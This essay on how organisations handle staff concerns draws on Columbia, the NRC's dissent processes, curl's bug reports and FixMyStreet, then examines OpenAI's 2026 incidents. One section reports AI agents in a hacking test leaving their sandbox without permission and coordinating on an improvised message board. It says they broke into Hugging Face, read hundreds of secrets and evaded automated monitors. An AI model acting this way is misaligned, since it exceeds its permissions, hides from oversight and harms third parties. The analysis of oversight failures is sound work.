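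When Rocha learned that NASA would not ask for pictures, he wrote an e-mail calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible". He also mentioned the safety posters around the site about the need to speak up if something was not safe, according to *Email message shows shuttle engineer's concern* (2003). He never sent the e-mail, and told the accident board that he did not want to jump the chain of command. He later said he regretted staying silent at a meeting of Ham's team. Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

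NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble, but the board concluded in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* that this did not match reality. Rocha officially had the right to speak, but he behaved as though he needed permission. An additional hotline might not have changed that unless he had seen colleagues use one without being thought disloyal.

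The three requests were also less independent than they look. They all had to go through the same small group of managers, so the reason for refusing one was a reason for refusing the others. An engineer at an AI company whose first report fails has the same problem if her second reporting channel also leads to the people who run the launch.

Drawing lessons from a disaster requires caution, because nobody writes a report on the many concerns that managers rightly dismissed. Furniss reported that Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, told Congress it was unknown whether pictures would have changed the outcome. The board also found that NASA already had enough information during the flight to determine the effect of the foam, according to the findings Spaceflight Now published. The pictures were therefore one of several ways NASA might have discovered the danger. The board counted at least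 eight missed opportunities besides the three requests.

### Routes round a supervisor at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC has tried to solve Rocha's problem by making disagreement with a supervisor an ordinary procedure. In its directive on differing opinions, it expects staff to discuss their views regularly with their immediate supervisor, who is therefore usually the first person they go to. An employee who remains unconvinced can use the Non-Concurrence Process, the Differing Professional Opinion Program, or a less formal open-door policy.

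| Route | When staff can use it | Who hears the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Open door | At any time | Any manager, up to the chairman and commissioners |
| Non-concurrence | While a document is still a draft | The managers who must sign it, and a more senior manager |
| Differing professional opinion | Once the agency has taken a position | Usually a panel of three, then a senior official |

The open door policy is the simplest channel to use because an employee only has to ask for a meeting. NRC (2014) describes it as a way to settle matters informally. An employee whose differing professional opinion is rejected can appeal to the executive director for operations, the agency's top staff official.

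The non-concurrence route would suit the engineer best. If her tests formed part of the document for Wednesday's launch review, she could decline to endorse it and put her reasons on file, and her manager could not remove them. But the NRC lets the person responsible for a document sign it before anyone has finished evaluating the objection if there is a "compelling reason", and at an AI company a launch date would soon count as one. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, recommended that anyone who plans to sign early be required to consult the director of the office that runs the process first.

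An employee cannot practically file a non-concurrence anonymously, because she is objecting to a document that she helped write or review. The NRC does accept anonymous differing professional opinions, which staff can use to challenge the outcome of a non-concurrence, but only after the decision has been made.

NRC staff rarely use the most formal route. The agency reports that they filed 28 differing professional opinions in the decade from 2004, or two to three a year. The number may be low because informal conversation settles most disagreements, as the agency believes, or because people are afraid to file. Harrison concluded that the count can rise or fall for good or bad reasons and is not a measure of success.

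Surveys give a better idea of how afraid people are. NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains the study of reprisal by a former manager of the two dissent programmes. In 2002, 37% of employees thought people could tell the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. By 2015 the share was 64%, although it had not changed significantly since 2009. In 2015, about 62% said they would be willing to use one of the two written procedures. About 15% would not, and 82% of those feared negative consequences, so fear deterred roughly 12% of all employees. The real share may be higher, because nearly a quarter were unsure and were not asked why. About a third of employees believed using the procedures harmed a person's career, and about half did not know.

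People who had used the procedures were much more negative. In 2013 the NRC surveyed employees who had filed non-concurrences, and three-quarters of those who answered reported poor performance reviews afterwards. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), 63% felt that colleagues or managers had excluded them from work activities, 25% thought they had missed a promotion, and 25% said that supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32% said that the agency had fully considered their views before making a decision.

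These percentages come from a small group, and people with a grievance had more reason to answer. They also reflect what people believed had happened to them. The agency's inspector general checked some of the claims in 2010 and confirmed that several people had received a lower score in the rating period after they filed, but he could not establish that filing was the cause. Some of them might already have been weak performers, or the dispute might have left them less time for other work. Employees deciding whether to file hear about the lower scores without hearing that the cause is uncertain.

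Very few employees made a formal complaint. The study found what may have been five reports of reprisal in three years. One possible reason is that the grievance process could involve the same supervisor and managers the complaint was about. The NRC let employees bypass their supervisor to raise technical disagreements, but an employee who faced reprisal for doing so might have to complain through that same supervisor.

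The NRC has disputed how much the study proves, describing it in the *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations* as neither a consensus product nor the agency's final analysis. But it acted on seven of the study's nine suggestions. By the time of that report, it was also considering a neutral fact-finding process for retaliation claims but had not chosen a design. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020) is more recent, so the 2015 results may no longer describe the agency.

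Managers complain instead that the procedures take too long. In the more than 400 criticisms Harrison collected, employees who filed objections mostly doubted whether the process worked, while the officials who decided on them mostly worried about the staff hours. Cases were in fact slow, according to the agency's records. He proposed keeping the process as open to objections as before but spending less staff time on minor or repeated ones, for example by having one person review them instead of three. This seems a better way to save time than asking supervisors to filter objections first, because a reviewer still reads each objection, even if they dismiss a weak one quickly, and the employee can still appeal.

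Outsiders can also request written dissent later, whereas objections made only in conversation leave no record to request. In September 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking the NRC's chairman for the non-concurrences that staff had filed during a sweeping revision of the agency's rules.

### What supervisors do better

Supervisors are still the best first recipient for many concerns. The engineer's manager may know that a colleague opened the connection on Thursday morning to install an update, and the engineer would then have her answer in five minutes. A compliance officer would need an explanation of the sandbox before he could ask the right person. Asking her manager takes the engineer almost no effort (*e* is close to zero), and she does not have to decide whether the matter is serious enough for a form.

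A supervisor can also act on the concern quickly. If the connection is a mistake, the manager can have it closed that afternoon, while a central team would have to find out who runs the sandbox and then persuade them to close it. Harrison likewise recommended more effort to resolve disagreements before they reach the NRC's formal procedures, with help from a mediator or an *ombudsman*, a neutral official who helps settle disputes. He acknowledged that nobody can measure how many disagreements informal discussion already resolves, so the belief that it resolves most of them rests largely on managers' impressions.

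A quick fix can hide a larger problem, though. Once the manager has closed the connection, he may see no reason to report the fault to the launch review or ask whether other teams' sandboxes have it too.

A company can keep the benefits of involving a supervisor without giving him a veto. The engineer could send her alert to her manager and the safety team at the same time, and he could add a comment if he thought she was mistaken. The reviewers would then have his knowledge of the project as well as her log. This arrangement might make some staff more hesitant to tell their manager about half-formed worries, so an informal question to him should not automatically trigger a report.

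If a company insists on manager approval, it can set a time limit after which the concern is forwarded automatically. With a limit of one working day, the engineer's report would reach the safety team by Friday evening, and the team would have Monday and Tuesday to look at it. The company can also require a manager who wants to stop a concern to send written reasons to the safety team, so that refusing the engineer's report would take her manager more work than forwarding it. At the Food and Drug Administration, according to Harrison, a decision-maker who goes against the recommendation in a scientific dispute must explain the decision in a memo.

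## How reports are sorted and answered

If supervisors can no longer hold reports back, more reports reach the reviewers, who may not have time to read them all. A long form might then be useful, because people with weak concerns may decide not to fill it in. Whether it is justified depends on which reports it keeps out and how well the reviewers can sort the extra ones that an easier form would bring in.

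### Effort as a filter

In economics, an *ordeal* is a burden whose only use is to sort people. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) uses the idea to explain why tedious paperwork might improve a welfare programme. In its example, one eligible person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a payment and another only 10. If applying lowers each person's wellbeing by 11 units, only the first applies. She loses 11 units, but the government no longer pays somebody who would gain little.

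A reporting form may not work in the same way, because the people with the most serious concerns don't necessarily gain the most from reporting them. Welfare applicants receive the money themselves, but fixing a sandbox mostly benefits other people, so an engineer may put a low value *V* on a fix that matters a great deal to the public.

Nichols and Zeckhauser also make it a condition that the burden fall much more heavily on impostors than on the people the programme is for. At an AI company the opposite may be true. A concern that could stop a launch takes longer to write up than a complaint about a confusing dashboard, and it exposes the reporter to more anger.

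Too many reports can also make each one less informative. Banks have to report suspicious transactions to government agencies, which use the reports to choose whom to investigate. Banks that fail to report money laundering face fines. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models what happens when those fines are too high. In the model, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions that they hardly suspect, so the agencies can get less information even though they receive more reports. A bank that reported every transaction would give the agencies no clue about which ones it found suspicious.

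Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that in most countries, reports became more numerous and less informative even after a reform meant to prevent over-reporting. In the Netherlands, however, the number fell and the quality improved, which they attributed partly to differences in legal culture. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

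Banks over-report because they fear being fined for failing to report, not because reporting is easy. An AI company would create a similar incentive if it punished staff for not reporting something they had seen. An engineer would then have a reason to forward every odd log line, and reviewers couldn't tell which ones worried her. A shorter form also brings in weaker concerns, but only those that staff still think are worth a few minutes of their time.

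### Whom a burden keeps out

Field evidence on ordeals comes from people claiming benefits, who, unlike staff raising concerns, have no employer to fear. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied the effects of closing 118 local US Social Security Administration offices, which help people apply for disability benefits but do not decide who is medically eligible. Deshpande and Li compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later.

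After a closure, applications fell by 10% and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. The larger percentage fall in recipients suggests that the extra trouble did not mainly keep out weak claims. In an average postal area, the closure led to 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards every three months. Nearly 80% of the missing applications would therefore have succeeded, compared with about half of all applications before the closure. This is a rough estimate, because some people may have applied without help and failed for that reason.

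The closures had the largest effects on people with moderately severe conditions and little education. When Deshpande and Li counted only the most severe cases as deserving, they found that the closures benefited society on net. A long reporting form may have similar effects. An engineer with clear evidence of an imminent disaster will probably fill it in. The company is more likely to miss concerns like the sandbox log, which might be serious but nobody can judge yet.

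Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to congestion at neighbouring offices and only 4% to the longer drive. Yet the average wait for walk-in visitors had risen by less than five minutes, and the average processing time by 3.4 days. A company whose reviewers fall behind may therefore receive fewer good reports, as well as reading them late.

Two field experiments that Deshpande and Li cite supported the use of ordeals. In Indonesia, Alatas and colleagues found that making households apply for a welfare programme in person, instead of enrolling them automatically, mostly kept out richer households. In the United States, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo helped eligible people enrol for food assistance, which brought in people who were healthier and entitled to smaller payments.

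Deshpande and Li think the result depends on the type of burden and on who is close to giving up. A burden that takes time deters people whose time is valuable, while one that takes mental effort may deter the people a programme most wants to reach. Neither seems a good filter for technical concerns. In a launch week, the staff with the least time are often the ones running the tests, and a form that demands a polished argument favours confident writers. Exposure is an even worse filter because it deters people according to what they could lose. A foreign engineer whose visa depends on her job may keep quiet about a fault that a colleague with savings and citizenship would report.

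### Why the gain depends on triage

An invented example gives an idea of how good the sorting has to be. A channel that is easy to use brings in 200 reports, 10 of them serious, while one that is hard to use brings in 20, 5 of them serious. The reviewers have time to read 50 reports properly.

| Channel | Reports | Serious reports | Reports read | Serious reports read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
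| Easy, read at random | 200 | 10 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Easy, after a first sort | 200 | 10 | 50 | 8 |

Reviewers who pick at random from the easy channel read a quarter of the reports, so on average they see a quarter of the serious ones, fewer than they would see with the hard channel. The last row assumes that a quick first sort puts 80% of the serious reports among the 50 that reviewers read. Reviewers see more serious reports with the easy channel than with the hard one if the sort puts more than half of them in that group, which is only twice the share expected by chance.

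Sorting takes time too. If a proper reading takes two hours, the reviewers have 100 hours for their 50 readings. Skimming 200 reports for five minutes each uses about 17 hours, which leaves time for 42 readings. If the number of serious reports they read falls in proportion, it drops from 8 to 6.7, which is still more than 5. A fair comparison must also count the 60 hours that reviewers of the hard channel have left over and might use to find faults themselves.

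The first sort leaves 150 reports unread, two of them serious. If a company checked ten of these at random, it would have only about a 13% chance of finding at least one of the serious ones. It would have to sample for many months to learn what its sort tends to miss. This matters most for unfamiliar problems, because a sorter who looks for words or patterns from past incidents will rank a new kind of fault low every time.

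### Reports that machines help to write

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, have dealt with junk reports and then with too many good ones. In 2019 they began paying outsiders who found security flaws. Junk reports, many of them written with AI, became a serious problem during 2025. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that payments would stop on 31 January.

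He had already tried milder measures, according to the Linux news site LWN. He added a question to the form about whether reporters had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had. Bans failed because anyone could open a new account the next day, and public shaming reduced the number of junk reports but didn't stop them.

By April the junk had almost gone, but Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that almost all of them involved AI. He and his colleagues were confirming 15–16% as real vulnerabilities, slightly more than before the AI junk began, and a larger share of the rest described ordinary bugs. Ending the payments may have driven away people who sent junk. But maintainers of many other projects told him they were seeing the same trend, so better AI tools probably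 explain much of the change.

Takáts's model does not fit this second wave. The average report was as informative as before, but a small team had to check twice as many, and Stenberg expected the overload to get worse. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026) he announced that the project would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, except from customers with paid support contracts. Afterwards, in *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he recalled only one report during the break, sent to his private address, which he ignored. The maintainers felt relief within days and caught up on other work. Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the closure. An AI company that closed its reporting form for a month would also receive few reports, regardless of what was going wrong with its models.

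The people who reported to curl were outsiders, and some wanted the money. Staff usually aren't paid for reports, and an employee who sends junk cannot escape her reputation by opening a new account. But staff have the same writing tools, and the engineer could ask a model to turn one log line into a ten-page case in a few minutes.

The argument for keeping a long form is weaker if anybody can produce ten pages without effort, because a long report no longer shows that the sender thought the matter worth a day's work. Weak concerns would get through, and the form would make them slower to read. The risk of exposure and the need for permission would still deter people, but neither has much to do with whether a concern is correct.

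### A short notice first

In *two-step reporting*, the reporter sends a short notice and the recipient gathers the details later. The notice need only include what she saw, where she saw it, why it worries her, and the date of any decision that depends on it. The date lets reviewers judge how urgent a report is separately from how serious it is. For example, a modest flaw in a model launching on Wednesday needs review sooner than a grave flaw in a model due next year.

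On Thursday afternoon, the engineer attaches the log line and writes two sentences. On Friday, a reviewer gets the full log and the sandbox settings, checks whether anyone approved the connection, and talks to her by phone for ten minutes. He repeats the test on Monday. On Tuesday he writes a page for the launch review, by which point the engineer has spent less than half an hour on the report.

The reviewer is often better placed to do this work. He can ask for records she isn't allowed to see, and his questions attract less attention if asking them is his job. He also knows which details matter to the launch review, so he doesn't collect the rest.

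A shorter form means more work for reviewers. If they spend six hours gathering details for each full case as well as two hours reading, 50 cases take 400 hours instead of 100. Reviewers can reduce the total by starting with the phone call, since that will be enough to close some cases. But if a company shortens its form without hiring or reassigning reviewers, the delay will only move from filing reports to reviewing them.

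A reporting channel also needs software that lets the reporter and the people handling the report talk to each other. *curl security moves again* (2026) lists what curl's maintainers wanted in a new reporting tool. They wanted the reporter and the security team to be able to discuss a report in one place, with notes that only the team could see. They also wanted tags for counting types of report and limits on how often one person could submit.

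### Reviewers, deadlines and appeals

The people who best understand a sandbox log are often those who built the sandbox or want the launch to go ahead, so a company may have trouble finding a reviewer who is both expert and independent. It could ask an engineer from another team to judge the report, and let the sandbox's builders explain the settings but not close the case.

The check for conflicts of interest should come before anyone opens the report. If the notice names the system and the launch, software can look up who is responsible for them on a list and send the report to someone else. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer might often have a conflict of interest in reports about his own policy.

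Deadlines for reviewing reports work best when they depend on the decision each report affects. Suppose ten reports arrive each working day and reviewers finish eight. After four weeks, 40 reports are waiting, which is five days' work. If reviewers take them in order of arrival, they will not reach the engineer's report from Thursday afternoon until the following Thursday at the earliest, a day after the launch review. If they start with the reports that affect the nearest decision, they can read it on Friday, and the others wait only slightly longer.

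A deadline for answering reports also needs a consequence for missing it. Curl belongs to a scheme for numbering security flaws whose rules require an answer within 72 hours for some critical ones. When somebody reminded Stenberg of this before the July closure, he replied that the project could ignore such reports and that the body above it in the scheme could step in if necessary. Nothing critical came up, so nobody had to test this. An AI company could instead list every concern that reviewers have not finished with as an open item on the launch agenda. The people who want to launch would then have a reason to press for a faster review.

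Even a good reviewer will dismiss some serious concerns, so reporters need a way to appeal to a second reviewer. In the invented example, the first sort left two serious reports unread. If half of the people who sent them appeal, and the second reviewer recognises 80% of serious reports, the company recovers 0.8 of a report on average, raising the total from 8 to 8.8. The second reviewer should form a view before reading the first one's reasons, or the two are likely to make the same mistake. Reporters also need to be told when their report is closed, or they won't know to appeal.

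### What an answer does to the next report

The best figures on how results affect later reporting come from FixMyStreet, a British website where people report problems such as potholes and broken streetlights to their local council. Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, in *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, analysed 399,364 reports that 154,957 people made between 2007 and 2013. Their model is the reporting rule without *x*, which makes sense because people risk nothing by complaining about a pothole.

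Of the users whose first problem was marked as fixed, 24.1% sent a second report, compared with 13.6% of the others. But users often marked their own problems as fixed, and people who return to the site to do that are more likely to report again anyway. Sjoberg and his co-authors therefore left those users out and counted a fix only if the council or another user had recorded it within 35 days. They estimated that 18.2% of people would report again after a fix and 11.6% without one, a relative increase of 57%.

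The researchers do not claim to have proved that the fix caused the second report, because people who describe a problem well may get more fixes and also report more often. They therefore controlled for whether the first report included a photo and, in a separate check, compared reports within 187 detailed categories of problem. Comparing within categories hardly changed the result. Over the following year, though, an early fix predicted the total number of reports less well than the photo did, so persistent reporting seems to depend more on temperament than on early success.

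One user had sent 2,108 reports, and the charity that runs the site confirmed that the reports were genuine. A limit on submissions per person, like the one curl's maintainers wanted, would have cut off this user. An AI company should check who its most frequent reporters are before restricting them.

The FixMyStreet study measured whether problems were fixed, not whether users got replies, and none of the users was reporting an employer. Studies of staff support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Employees in Milliken's interviews mentioned futility, and hospital staff in Kuwait mentioned a lack of feedback, but these were their own explanations of their behaviour. Neither study varied the feedback to test whether behaviour changed.

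Sjoberg and colleagues assume that people revise their estimate of *p* after each attempt. Suppose the engineer holds her estimate of 0.25 as firmly as if she had seen four reports, one of which worked. If her company ignores her first report, she has seen one success in five, and her estimate falls to 0.20. A second ignored report lowers it to 0.17 and a third to 0.14. In the earlier example with the two-hour form, she needed *p* to be above 0.15, so she gives up after the third. If the company had fixed the problem after her first report, her estimate would have risen to 0.40.

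Rejecting a report with reasons should do less damage than not answering it. If a staff member reports a log line that shows a connection, and the reviewer tells her that a colleague had opened it to install an update, she learns that the log line was harmless and that somebody checked. She has no reason to think a real fault would get less attention. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a member of the security team acknowledges each report so that the reporter knows a human has seen it, and the team explains every rejection.

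Reviewers who reply to reports have less time to read them. In the invented example, answering all 200 reports at five minutes each would take about 17 hours, as long as reading eight reports properly. But reviewers read only 50 of the reports in full. If the other 150 people hear nothing, three-quarters of those who used the easy channel will have some reason to think nobody read their reports. A reviewer who has already skimmed a report could write a two-line reply in less than five minutes, explaining why it was set aside and naming the person to contact if the reporter disagrees.

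## Staff warnings at AI companies and where they stopped

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw something very similar to the hypothetical engineer's odd log line. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools) had reached the internet from a research environment when they were not allowed to. The team also saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised to communicate with one another. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

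Most of what outsiders know about the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI's own technical report on the attack, published in August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, independently reviewed the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

### The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

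In its account of May, OpenAI does not name the team or say whom it told. On 6 July, about six weeks later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board, so the news had stopped somewhere between the team and those leaders. The team may not have thought the message board worth reporting. OpenAI describes *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by a method its developers did not intend, as a common problem, and researchers who often see models cheat may treat one more case as routine. Or the team may have told a manager who saw it as a research problem and had no reason to call security.

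On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can hack, and saw that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. The warning had quickly reached someone with the expertise to trace it, so the failure was in triage. The explanation probably reassured the responders, since they would expect hacking during a hacking test. They also seem not to have told the leaders about the message board, or at least not to have made its importance clear.

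The on-call staff may also have had poor incentives. Suppose that 19 out of 20 such alerts are harmless and that each pause delays a test by half a day. Pausing every time would delay testing by a total of ten days for each serious incident it prevented. That would be worthwhile for the company, and even more so for Hugging Face, but the person on call would have annoyed colleagues 19 times over harmless alerts. Outsiders can't tell whether the decision on 27 June was careless without knowing how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless that summer.

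Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity made a shared internal service unavailable. Responders investigating the next day found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline that day and had fixes in place by the end of 6 July. It also told the software's developer about the flaw. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again on 8 July.

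This warning did reach people who could act, and they did so within hours. But they repaired the software without knowing about the message board, which both the May team and the June responders had seen. As with the requests for pictures of Columbia, the people who could decide were not in touch with the people who had the missing information. The quick repair may have made the larger problem harder to see.

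Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack itself while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked it whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring alert led responders back to ExploitGym. They began stopping the test about five and a half hours later, and in that time agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, stored in OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and OpenAI then realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

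OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The late-May observation came 46 days before the break-in began, and the June alert 14 days before. Of all these warnings, only the one in May is recorded as something staff noticed without an alert or an outage. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks but put less effort into avoiding humans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A person reading a log may therefore catch what a tool misses, but she needs somewhere to report it.

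### What OpenAI changed in its escalation

After the attack, OpenAI connected its monitoring of models' written reasoning to a system that notifies security and research staff. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and they are allowed to end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also developing software to stop a test if nobody answers the page.

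The change in the default probably matters more than the speed. On 27 June the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under the new rule, it would have stopped unless somebody could show that the alert was false, and the on-call staff could have pointed to the rule if colleagues complained. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But the June alert gave the company two weeks' warning, so an earlier alert alone would not have been enough.

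OpenAI also plans to add a protocol for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what a system's developers intended) to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. The protocol will set out which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, who must join the response, and who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. OpenAI explains that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. This is the same design fault as a form with no suitable box, and it may be why neither the May team nor the June responders passed the news on.

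The protocol will cover what employees detect as well as what monitors detect, but the 30-minute targets apply only to monitor alerts. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns also sets no deadline for safety concerns.

In September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had broken through the new safeguards and reached the internet, and a review of past activity found other unauthorised access that nobody had detected. By November the company had introduced a system called Control Room that lets it follow and quickly stop the work that models do internally, according to Inc. Russia, a business news site.

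### E-mails that executives answered with a no

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by e-mail that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no new security measures. The New York Times, which had seen the messages, reported this in late September 2026 in an article that DT Next republished.

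The channel itself worked well. An e-mail takes minutes to write, and these two needed nobody's approval. They reached people who could have ordered more monitoring, and they got an answer. A shorter form or an anonymous hotline would have changed none of this. The decision-makers heard the concern and rejected it, so this was not escalation suppression.

The two employees lacked a decision-maker who wasn't also responsible for the release date. OpenAI's Compliance team can pass a concern to the board's safety committee, but an employee who has been refused by a top executive may see little point in asking a team that works for the same executives. A company could require executives who refuse a safety request to send their reasons to the board. Executives might still refuse, but they would find it harder to justify a refusal by citing deadlines to board members who don't share those deadlines.

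Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, told the Times that the company takes any safety concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. He did not dispute the e-mails, according to the Times. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, and it relies on the workers for its account of what happened after the e-mails. However, OpenAI's technical report supports the substance of what they said. In it, the company acknowledges that it had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding, and less on research work such as these tests.

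Other workers told the Times that staff had raised concerns for months about monitoring and about weaknesses in the company's software, and that managers dismissed the concerns or acted too slowly. Outsiders also had trouble. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, said that his team used OpenAI's official reporting programme to report a flaw that exposed users' private chats, and that the report went unaddressed. It reached the right engineers only when he directly contacted friends at the company and its security chief. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. The official channel had failed at triage, and somebody without friends at OpenAI might have given up.

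### Years of warnings about security

Some concerns reached company leaders and still had little effect for years. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees had warned top leaders and the board about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 (The Indian Express, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*). One worry was that anyone with access to the company's code could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some employees came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

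In 2023 a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He showed it to some board members later that year, after an outsider had hacked into OpenAI and taken details about GPT-4. Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models, and that staff often modified those tools without checking the changes for security problems.

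OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security, restricts access to its most sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources said that in August an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. This followed the Hugging Face attack, which probably did more to prompt the move than the years of warnings, though the warnings may have helped the company choose what to fix.

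A company may respond slowly to security warnings for reasons other than negligence. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep an open research culture because it attracts staff and helps them make discoveries, and each restriction on access makes that culture harder to keep. Staff may also worry about the restrictions themselves, since locking down documents would leave fewer people able to notice a problem in another team's tests.

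### The account of the Tumbler Ridge attacker

Some staff concerns are about how people use a model. In June 2025, OpenAI employees flagged a ChatGPT account because of conversations about gun violence, and the company closed it. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police, but OpenAI did not do so until after the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026.

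Reports differ on who decided not to alert the police. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, some of the employees urged senior management to contact the police, and the company declined. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) reports that the staff group itself decided against it after a debate. Both articles draw on the Wall Street Journal. Lawsuits filed later allege that the global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

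Which version is true affects what a better channel could have done. If the staff talked themselves out of it, they might have needed an outside expert on threats of violence. If senior managers declined, an appeal might have helped. If a team concerned with the company's reputation overruled safety staff, the problem was who had the authority to decide. In all three versions, employees noticed the problem, raised it and discussed it with colleagues.

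OpenAI said the account did not meet its threshold for a referral to police, which required signs of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company told a Canadian radio station that it avoids referring too many people because surprise police visits can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). These concerns are valid. If a thousand accounts look equally alarming and one belongs to a future attacker, a lower threshold would send the police to 999 people who would never have attacked anyone. But the employees who read the conversations may have seen something that the rule did not capture, and their judgement carried little weight under a fixed threshold.

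After the attack, OpenAI promised the Canadian government it would strengthen its rules on contacting the police and set up a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. The company had also found that the attacker had opened a second account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

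### From exit agreements to the "Right to Warn"

Before 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, so staff had a reason to keep quiet even after leaving. After press coverage in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's equity for refusing to sign, and Altman claimed he had not known about the provision, according to *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*. *OpenAI Exodus*, a commentary from the time, demanded that the company also release everyone who had already signed.

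The 13 current and former employees who wrote the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" that June wanted wider changes. They asked AI companies to accept four principles, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* sets out. Companies would stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism. They would set up a verifiably anonymous process for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent organisations. They would let staff discuss risks in public if they protected trade secrets. They would not punish anyone who shared confidential information about risks after other methods had failed.

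OpenAI has since opened an anonymous reporting line, but AIWI found no direct route from it to the board's safety committee. The company has not accepted that staff may take confidential information to independent organisations, and a bitter dispute arose over this in October 2026.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

Around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR.

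OpenAI says it dismissed the three employees for violating clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that they had broken those policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Its research leaders denied in a public note that OpenAI has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The company generally keeps individual employment matters private and did not disclose exactly what the three had done.

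The three give a different account. Korbak said that OpenAI put nothing in writing but told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that he had warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor what agents think, and that he believes this was the real reason he was fired. Balesni said that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property.

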